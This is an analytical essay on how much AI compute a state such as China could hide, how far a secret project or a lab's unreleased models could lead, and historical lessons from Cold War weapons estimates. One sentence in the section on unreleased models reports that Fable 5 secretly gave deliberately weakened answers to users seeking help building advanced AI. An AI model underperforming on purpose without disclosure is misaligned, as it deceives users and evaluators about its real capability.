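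In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including perhaps as much as 500 tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program. After the invasion in 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. An informant had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Most of the agencies had also thought that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for rockets. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had been surprised in 1991 to learn that they had underestimated Iraq, which made them determined not to do so again.

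### Why some estimates were too high and others too low

Better observation corrected the overestimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, but it did not prevent the underestimates that followed. Wohlstetter found that officials were very accurate about launchers the Soviets had already started to build. On average, their estimates were 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for missiles on submarines. But for ICBMs the Soviets had not yet started to build, the number added was on average three times the forecast. Satellites could photograph existing silos, but they could not show whether the Soviets would decide to build more. Photographs of Chinese data centers should likewise reveal more about China's computing power this year than about its computing power three years from now.

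Estimates also depended on who made them. In June 1961 the agencies still disagreed about how many ICBM launchers the Soviets had. Most thought 50 to 100, the State Department's analysts thought 75 to 125, and the Air Force thought at least 120. The Army and Navy thought there were only "a few", which was correct. The Air Force wanted money for its missiles and bombers. The Army and Navy were competing with it for the same budget, so their low figure may not show that they were better analysts. Institutional interest cannot explain every error, because the defense secretaries in Wohlstetter's study guessed low even though they were using their forecasts to justify spending.

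Whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a rival's weapons seems to depend more on whether the rival is bluffing or hiding them than on secrecy alone. Soviet secrecy was strict both in 1949, when the Americans guessed low, and in 1960, when they guessed high. By 1960 Khrushchev wanted to look strong, and American analysts overestimated his missiles. Foreign analysts underestimated programmes that were being hidden, including Stalin's bomb project, Iraq's enrichment plants and the later Soviet biological weapons programme. Iraq's conduct in 2002 was harder to interpret. Saddam Hussein told inspectors the truth when he denied having banned weapons, but he had also wanted Iran to believe that he might have some.

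Analysts may also overcorrect for their previous mistake. Wohlstetter argued that even the missile gap was partly a reaction to an earlier error, when analysts expected the first Soviet ICBM test to come later than it did. The best evidence for this effect is from Iraq, where investigators could question the analysts. In the other cases it is mostly inferred from the order of events, and random errors would also sometimes alternate between overestimates and underestimates.

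### Why famous failures do not give the odds

Nobody can use these four overestimates and three underestimates to calculate how often estimates of hidden programs are too high without knowing how many other estimates were about right. People remember these cases because the errors were large or had serious consequences. Few remember that the agencies' estimates from 1954 to early 1957 were nearly right about when the first Soviet ICBMs would enter service. Garthoff also lists smaller errors from the 1950s, when analysts underestimated Soviet military spending and medium bombers and overestimated submarines and fighters.

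The cases show how large the errors can be. The bomber forecast was more than three times too high, and the missile forecast at least 35 times too high. The atomic forecast of January 1950 shows that even a worst-case estimate can underestimate a rival if analysts are wrong about what limits that rival.

Past estimates also show that analysts can exaggerate one threat while missing another. During the missile gap, the Americans greatly underestimated the number of shorter-range Soviet missiles, most of which threatened Europe. Wohlstetter calculated that for 1963 this error roughly offset the overestimate of ICBMs. The Americans had assumed the Soviets would prioritise weapons that could reach the United States. Similarly, Americans who assume that China has a secret model rivalling the best American one could overlook Chinese progress on cheaper models or robots.

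A forecast that was too high for its target date can still come true later. In June 1961 the US Air Force predicted that the Soviets would have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966. Garthoff notes that they reached that number in 1971, but by then the United States had carried out a large missile build-up, and the Soviets may have been responding to it.

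## How many AI chips a state could hide

Outsiders have two ways to estimate the most chips a state could be hiding. They can set an upper limit on the total by counting the chips that manufacturers have made and subtracting those whose owners they know. They can also search for the sites, which limits how many chips could be running in one place unnoticed, because thousands of AI chips running together need a lot of power and cooling, and somebody has to build the place that holds them.

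Counting AI chips works fairly well because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

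### Counting China's chips

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria estimated that China could use computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. His 90% confidence range was 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
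| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, press investigations and a simulation |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and estimates of shipments |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known data centers abroad, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

The first three parts are inside China and total about 1.8 million H100e. That is 9% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world, close to the 10% share that Bogaart and colleagues gave. The fourth part is chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet.

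Nearly half of the legal imports, measured in H100e, are H20s. Nvidia designed this chip to stay within American export limits, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. An H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100 but moves data in and out of memory very quickly, so it is arguably better at running trained models. Nick Corvino cautions in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* that a single total is incomplete.

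Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic computing power. A planner estimating how much it could make in future would get a much higher bound by looking only at the factories of SMIC, its manufacturer, than by also considering memory. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could produce tens of millions of Huawei AI processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. But those processors also need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI puts Nvidia's usable memory in 2026 at 73 times Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's computing power, even under what it called very aggressive assumptions, including two million Huawei AI chips in 2026.

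Estimates of chip smuggling can change with a single court case. Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100 equivalents. He raised it to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure of 660,000 H100e for all smuggling through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers listed alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate channels, which totaled about 282,000 H100e, including 252,000 from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. They then had to guess what share of the smuggling had been detected. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80%, and 2.8 million at 10%.

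As a check, the researchers also multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the volume each seemed to handle. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The rough agreement makes a total of several million less likely. But the dealer method depends on what journalists could observe, and the researchers assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such dealers. If a state agency had imported chips for itself, journalists would probably not have found them.

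Remote access is the largest and least certain part of the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The true figure is probably near the low end if press reports are accurate. Zakaria asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would tell him. The US government could learn much more by requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. Rented chips would be a poor basis for a secret state project, since their owners can see how heavily customers use them and can cut off access.

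### Adding up the ranges

Zakaria's range for the total is almost exactly what one gets by adding the low ends of the four ranges and then the high ends:

395,000 + 193,500 + 560,000 + 600,000 = 1.75 million

570,000 + 1,345,000 + 1,100,000 + 1,800,000 = 4.82 million

If the errors in the four parts are independent, they partly cancel out, so this range is too wide for 90% confidence. To approximate the true range, one can take the distance from each central estimate to the end of its range, square the distances, add them and take the square root. In thousands of H100e:

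upper margin = √(110² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,200

lower margin = √(65² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 610

The 90% range would then be about 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e.

The errors may not be independent. Weak enforcement, for example, would raise both smuggling and remote access, but companies that can rent chips abroad have less need to smuggle them. Either way, a planner who uses 4.8 million instead of 4.0 million overestimates by only about 20%, a much smaller error than multiplying upper values together can produce.

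### Estimating chips from their use

For the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino instead estimated how much computing China's AI services and training runs require. He and Zakaria did not compare numbers until both had finished.

By this estimate, chatbots, business software, video recommendations and other services would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips in service are busy only about 55% of the time, so companies need about 431,000 H100e to provide those services. Training needs another 128,000, which makes a minimum of about 558,000. Corvino then assumed that this minimum was only 20% of all the chips China had acquired, because others were in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

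558,000 / 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e

The match with Zakaria's total is weaker evidence than it looks, because four-fifths of Corvino's total comes from the 20% rate, which Corvino took from conversations and from the range others had proposed. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The Chinese government reported in July 2026 that the country's computing facilities were running at 71.4% of capacity, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Substituting that rate for Corvino's would reduce the total to only about 780,000 H100e, but the two may not be directly comparable because the government's figure may well leave out chips that are not yet installed.

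The method is also bad at finding hidden chips, because a secret military project has no public users whose demand an analyst could estimate. Corvino allowed 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses combined, and was less confident in that number than in any other.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a tour that included Moonshot's headquarters, reported that compute shortages were holding back Chinese AI. The state could still have a secret reserve, but a large one would deprive the companies it wants to compete with America's of chips they need.

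### The claim of 6,000 times more computing power

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of computing power thousands of times larger than publicly reported. The article, which The Star reprinted as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compares an official Chinese total with the country's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers.

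China's official total for intelligent computing capacity was 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 × 10^18 operations a second. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, announced it on April 21, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Dividing that total by 6,000 gives about 0.3 exaflops for the Chinese machines in the ranking.

That baseline is very low because owners enter the Top500 voluntarily, and China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines. The Top500 also measures arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses shorter numbers that chips can process much faster. The article noted that the two figures were not directly comparable and gave an adjusted Chinese total of 120 to 230 exaflops. This correction reduces the multiple from 6,000 to between about 400 and 700. Most of the remaining gap probably comes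 from AI data centers that nobody entered in the ranking.

The same kind of comparison would make the United States look secretive. American AI chips come to perhaps 14 million H100e, or about 14,000 exaflops. The fastest American machine in the ranking, El Capitan, runs at about 1.8 exaflops, so the national total is almost 8,000 times higher. (The multiple would be smaller against all the listed American machines together.)

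CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, specified that the official total refers to 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do about 0.989 × 10^15 such operations a second, so the total is easy to convert:

(1,882 × 10^18) / (0.989 × 10^15) = 1.9 million H100e

This is well below ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million and close to its 1.8 million for chips inside China. For the end of 2025, which is nearer the date of ChinaTalk's data, Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gave an official total that converts to 1.6 million H100e. The Chinese government had therefore announced the supposedly dark compute itself, and outside analysts had already estimated a similar amount.

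The official total could still be wrong, because local authorities might exaggerate their capacity or owners of smuggled chips might not report them. Xinhua (2026) reported that the total had grown 177% in a year, to 2,185 exaflops at the end of June. That is about 2.2 million H100e, 600,000 more than at the end of 2025. Outsiders cannot tell from the total how much of this increase came from new chips rather than better reporting. In either case, a count of China's chips goes out of date within months.

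### How small a site outsiders can detect

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what satellite images show about sites that use at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Analysts can identify substations, generators and cooling equipment, and follow construction over time. In two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced. But the images don't show the chips inside the buildings, so analysts can only make a broad estimate of a site's capacity.

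According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find AI data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100e. An automated classifier found every data center above that size in a test sample and missed every one below it. From above, a site with 1,000 H100e is hard to tell from other commercial buildings, and 100 H100e would fit in a shipping container.

These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They also note that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

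A developer can also divide a training run among several sites, which makes searching for buildings less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centers. Each would have 5,000 chips and use about 6 megawatts, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide such clusters, so they recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

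Inspectors with access to electricity meters can find much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) studied the American grid in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Sixteen H100s with their cooling use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. If they had their own meter, a utility could almost always spot them. They would be harder to find at a site that already used much more electricity, so Parshall calculated how many random inspections it would take to find them there.

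A training run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 of these small clusters running for two years. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask one. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster, the chance of finding none in n inspections has to be 5%:

(1 − 130/235,000)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 5,400

That is about 2,700 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety officials already carry out. Larger clusters could be hidden in fewer places, since only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask 20,000 chips.

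These results are encouraging for a government looking for secret chips on its own territory, but they don't help American analysts much with China, where Chinese officials control the meters and foreign inspectors could enter only under an agreement.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could put the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. A rich state could accept the cost and delay, but satellites would probably detect the construction or the repeated maintenance visits. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to evade a treaty would find it harder to hide chips underwater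 than on land.

### How many chips could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten used chip counts again to put a rough bound on the largest hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (apparently measured in H100 equivalents) to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and the remaining 3.36 million to other owners, including some smaller companies whose names are known. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that analysts could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

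That million is a judgment and covers the whole world. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar number for China alone. Combining the upper margins for legal imports, smuggling and domestic production in the same way as before gives an upper limit of about 2.7 million H100e inside China, or 900,000 above the central estimate. Smuggling accounts for nearly all of the difference. Both results rely on Epoch's data, so they are not independent, but they suggest that a worst case of several million uncounted chips would be hard to defend. Still, 900,000 H100e would exceed the roughly 660,000 that the American AI company xAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

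A state could also hide chips that analysts have already counted. Analysts may know who bought a chip without knowing where it is. The data centers Epoch has identified hold only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although Epoch looked only for large ones. The Chinese government could take chips from a company for a secret project, but the company would then have fewer to use, and its engineers and customers might notice. A planner who assumes that the secret project has these chips and that the company still has all of its own is counting them twice.

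### Beijing Military City

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command center about 30 kilometers southwest of Beijing. Some intelligence analysts called it Beijing Military City. Satellite images showed a construction site of roughly 1,500 acres with deep holes, which experts thought were for bunkers to protect military leaders in a war. Some people have since speculated that the site could also hold a secret AI data center.

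The military command center under construction in China could hide AI chips. An army would probably want computers there, 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and satellites cannot see inside a bunker. But the same is true of many other large, guarded construction sites in China. The newspaper's report described bunkers and command posts and gave no evidence of AI chips.

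Analysts could look for signs of a large hidden cluster. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would use about 150 megawatts, so even underground it would need a large power supply and a way to get rid of the heat. If satellite images would probably have shown this equipment but have not, that is evidence against a large cluster, just as the missing tail numbers were evidence against a large fleet of Soviet bombers. It would be only weak evidence against a cluster of a few thousand chips, but that would be a fraction of one percent of China's total. Finding an underground data center would also not mean that China had more chips than analysts thought, because the chips would have come from imports, smugglers or Chinese factories, and the estimates for those sources already allow for chips whose location is unknown.

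## How large a secret lead hidden chips and unreleased models could give

Hidden chips threaten a rival only if they can produce a strong model. An analyst can estimate the largest training run the chips could complete, compare it with the leading developers' runs and express the difference in months. This estimate leaves out better methods, stolen models and unreleased models, so the analyst has to judge those separately.

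### From chips to a training run

Suppose a state has put 100,000 H100s into a secret project and runs them at 40% of full speed for 180 days, or 15.6 million seconds. Their training compute would be:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 15.6 million ≈ 6 × 10^26 operations

China has at least one known site of about this size. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100e, so Horinger has roughly 105,000.

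A hidden cluster like this could support a training run slightly larger than the largest one that outsiders know of. Epoch AI estimates that that run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and outsiders can only guess at the training compute of many newer models. Their guesses for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, are around 10^27 operations.

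Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate it grows 2.9-fold in eight months, so a new frontier model in December 2026 would take about 3 × 10^27 operations, five times what the hidden cluster could do in 180 days.

The secret project could train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods. A nine-month run would give the project about 9 × 10^26 operations, still less than a third of what the frontier run used.

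### From compute to months

To turn a shortfall into time, an analyst asks how long ago the leaders were using the amount of compute that the secret project has now:

months behind = 12 × ln(shortfall) / ln(annual growth)

If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold shortfall equals 20 months of growth. At the current fivefold rate it equals 17 months, and at sixfold, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range, 15 months. Training compute may not keep growing this fast, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortfall would equal 30 months of growth.

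The table applies the fivefold rate to hidden clusters of different sizes, each training for 180 days.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | Training compute | Compared with a run of 3 × 10^27 | Difference in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 × 10^25 | 48 times smaller | 29 behind |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10^26 | 5 times smaller | 12 behind |
| 500,000 | 3 × 10^27 | About equal | Level |
| 900,000 | 5.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 times larger | 5 ahead |

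The largest cluster is roughly the size of the margin by which China's chip total could exceed the central estimate. The table is also based on the assumption, favorable to the project, that it puts every chip into one run and keeps none for experiments.

The formula compares amounts of compute, but developers with the same compute can have very different models. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, which the formula converts to a 15-month lag. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI's figures, the first American model to score as high, GPT-5.4 Pro, had come out only about four months earlier. National totals are a poor measure of the compute used in a single training run, but a follower can also use methods that the leader did not have a year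 ago, or train on the leader's outputs.

Extra compute doesn't guarantee a lead either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements in method that other labs had made. The true differences are therefore probably smaller than those in the table, whether a project is behind or ahead.

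### Secret methods and stolen models

A secret method that doubled what a lab got out of every operation would help as much as doubling its chips, which is about five months of growth at the current rate. Such methods probably exist on both sides. Nolan (2025) described two Chinese techniques for making models more efficient, one from Tencent and one from DeepSeek, and mentioned an argument that Western labs might already have been using them quietly.

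A project with few chips is less likely to find such methods first. An analyst told Transformer that the large companies spend much of their compute on experiments to learn which training recipes work best. A hidden project could instead copy other people's discoveries, which would help it keep up but not give it a lead.

The project could skip the whole training run by stealing a model. A 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warned that thieves could steal models from today's top AI data centers, and probably from those under construction. A thief who took an unreleased model would immediately be ahead of everything on public sale, but no further ahead than the victim.

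### Models that developers keep to themselves

A leading laboratory always has some secret lead, because it uses its newest models before anyone else can. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put this period at weeks or months in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. This period has grown more important since April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. The company had been using an early version since February 24. Anthropic instead gave the model to Amazon Web Services and other partners in Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix software flaws before attackers could use them. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first model for which Anthropic published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, without selling the model.

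Anthropic released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public on June 9, which was 15 weeks after its staff had started using Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, and that model scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index, within the margin of error of Fable 5's 162.5. If Mythos Preview was no better overall than Fable 5, Anthropic's lead over public models in general ability lasted about two months. Its lead in hacking probably lasted longer. Its lead over OpenAI's unreleased models was presumably shorter, since OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 Pro before releasing it.

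Testing a public model can also underestimate what its developer has. *Behold Mythos!* reports that when users asked Fable 5 for help building advanced AI, it at first gave deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic has since changed this. AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests* reported that the company later disclosed an internal "Model 2" that beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's own test of research and development tasks. In November, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008, according to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026).

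A few months' lead is worth more when the field moves faster. *METR Time Horizons* found that the length of tasks models could complete doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the 15 weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the release of Fable 5 were enough for one doubling.

Outsiders have struggled to measure how much a laboratory's own models speed up its research. In May, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

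METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated, according to a summary by Globaia, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to AI. When it added other labs' models to the earlier trend, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic's best public score on Epoch AI's index also rose faster, from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, which is about twice the usual rate of 14 points a year, although two scores are a weak basis for a trend.

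### A Chinese model known only by rumour

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagined how Beijing might respond to a Chinese model as strong as Mythos. In the most secretive of its three scenarios, the state requires companies to report every major update and takes exclusive access to GLM 6, a fictional model from Z.ai. Z.ai gives the full model to ministries and the military and releases a weakened version to the public. Parts of the deal leak to the press, but outsiders can't prove how good the model is until unexplained cyberattacks begin.

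Three of the writers put the probability of this at 10%, 15% and 20%, partly because Chinese companies had done so well without state control. Irene Zhang put it at 45%, citing China's history of secret weapons programs. She also argued that a model is in many ways easier to hide than mines and factories, because so many companies already train and run AI.

Even in this scenario, China's secret model does not give it a lead. GLM 6 only matches a model that Americans have had for months, which is why the Chinese state first uses it against less prepared countries. In reality, Moonshot openly released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first Chinese model known to roughly match Mythos 5 at hacking. Beijing did not keep that model secret, though a ministry could still have a stronger one.

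### The covert project in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed recent analysis of a secret state project. In its main plan, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan, so it had to consider whether either country could cheat.

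Plan A assumes that a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research, so the project has 1/200 of the world's research compute. At today's fivefold annual growth, that would put it more than three years behind the world total in compute, and 22 months behind a single developer with a tenth of the research compute. Plan A concludes that the project would advance very slowly as long as few new methods leak to it. Plan A therefore tries to make progress come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy.

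One critic replied that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which a small covert project could then use. Defenders answered that Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of new methods, and one estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. But another commenter pointed out that suppressing research could leave easy improvements undiscovered, so a secret project that found one would gain more from it.

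The critic would restrict publication and station Chinese officials in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. One objection was that both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could secretly run it. Another was that China would catch up during the pause, leaving America with no lead if the agreement collapsed. The authors expect that by 2040, lie detectors and better ways of inspecting computers will make them very confident that no covert project exists. They think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size even without those inventions, but are less sure.

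The covert project is weak in Plan A mainly because everyone else has so many chips. If countries dismantled the chip supply chain instead, as some critics would prefer, even 100,000 hidden chips might give a state a real advantage.

### What secrecy costs a developer

A company that withholds its best model gives up income it needs to pay for the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of an annual industry report. Anthropic must also make $265.6 billion in fixed payments for computing even if it sells nothing, according to Linford's *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (2026).

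A state could afford to keep a model unreleased and earn nothing from it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that pooling American compute in one organization would probably bring larger training runs forward by about a year. The Chinese government could also pool its companies' chips, but probably not in secret.

Secrecy also deprives a developer of users, who find faults and uses its staff have missed. It makes hiring difficult too. Zhang thinks staff may be the weak point of a secret Chinese project, because China has few star researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. If several stopped publishing at once, their colleagues would probably ask why.

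A secret project also has to judge its own model without outside testers. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as employees and kept no veto over what they published. A covert military laboratory could not give outsiders that access, so its leaders might overestimate their lead.

### Bounds in months

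A covert Chinese project could be at most about five months ahead of the best released American models on compute alone, and only if it had 900,000 hidden H100e, all devoted to one successful run. American labs' unreleased models would probably cut that lead to between one and three months. With 100,000 H100e, the largest hidden facility that Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out, the project would be about a year behind, or somewhat less if it copied well. The main uncertainty is how efficient its methods are, since each doubling of efficiency would gain it another five months.

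A reasonable estimate is that a leading laboratory's unreleased model is two to four months ahead of the public frontier. A cautious upper bound is seven months, about as long as OpenAI seems to have taken to release GPT-4 after the main part of its training. The main uncertainty is how much progress a laboratory now makes in a month. If METR's central estimate is right, four months at Anthropic in late 2026 produce as much progress as eight months did before the speedup. At the top of METR's range, they produce as much as a year did.

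## How secrecy, bluffing and safety warnings change what rivals assume

When a rival keeps its AI work secret, outsiders have to ask what it would gain from secrecy. A weak state may want to look strong to deter attack, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about his missiles. A strong state may understate its strength because its weapons could bring sanctions, an arms race or a preventive attack. A North Korean official once told visiting American scientists that if they went home and said the North had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it.

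A state can also exaggerate one weapon while hiding another. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how the Soviet military deceived American planners into overrating some of its forces in the 1970s. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, expected the Soviets to use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. A senior Soviet planner later said the military had considered these weapons secondary and meant them only for retaliation. In the same years, the Soviet Union was hiding the largest biological weapons program in the world.

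A state's silence about its weapons is ambiguous when strong states also have reasons to hide them. If strong states always showed their weapons, only weak ones would stay silent, and rivals could infer weakness from silence. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* considers a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and another that would attack if it were growing strong. Under some conditions, that country does best to reveal nothing.

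### Why armed and unarmed states both refuse inspectors

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that everyone knows has advanced weapons and a small power that starts without them. The small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack.

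Each side also knows something about itself that the other does not. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that wants to attack whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist that an armed opponent can usually deter. The small power is probably "normal" and wants weapons only for self-defense, but there is a small chance it is "crazy" and might share them with terrorists. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell whether the small power is normal or crazy.

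The model always has an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that neither side would gain by changing on its own, in which the big power learns whether the small power is armed, and another in which the small power never admits inspectors. The incentive to arm differs between these equilibria. Suppose, for example, that the small power loses 12 if attacked, weapons would reduce that loss by 10, and a weapons program costs 2 and succeeds half the time. The chance of attack is 50% if the big power knows the small power is unarmed and 10% if it knows the small power is armed.

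With full disclosure, a successful program cuts the small power's expected loss from 6 (50% of 12) to 0.2 (10% of 2). That saves 5.8, or 2.9 after allowing for the chance of failure, which is more than the program costs. The small power therefore always tries to arm.

With full ambiguity, weapons cannot deter an attack because the big power never sees them. They only help if an attack comes, so the program is worthwhile when

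0.5 × 10 × chance of attack > 2, or chance of attack > 40%

Under ambiguity, the chance of attack can settle at exactly 40% in equilibrium. At that level a normal small power is indifferent between arming and not arming, and it arms only some of the time. With disclosure, the small power ends up armed half the time and the chance of attack averages 30%. Ambiguity therefore reduces the spread of weapons but makes attack more likely, partly because some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed.

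An armed small power could prevent this mistake by admitting inspectors. It refuses because the big power might conclude that only a crazy government would show off its weapons, and attack for that reason. Armed and unarmed states therefore both refuse inspectors, so the big power cannot tell from a refusal which one it faces.

Hawks and doves never lose from this ambiguity, because inspections would not change what they do. Opportunists gain only if weapons programs are expensive enough for ambiguity to prevent many of them. For some values of the costs and probabilities, Baliga and Sjöström found another equilibrium, in which opportunists demand inspections even though this makes the small power certain to arm, while hawks and doves send a conciliatory message.

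The model supports the idea that secrecy can sometimes slow an arms build-up, but it doesn't fit AI races well. In the model, the big power already has its weapons and only chooses whether to attack. In an AI race, the leading country can respond to a hidden program by building faster, and the model leaves out that downside of secrecy.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Nixon announced on November 25, 1969, that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons program. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two countries deleted a ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive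 expansion of its own biological weapons program. A few months later, in April 1972, both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975.

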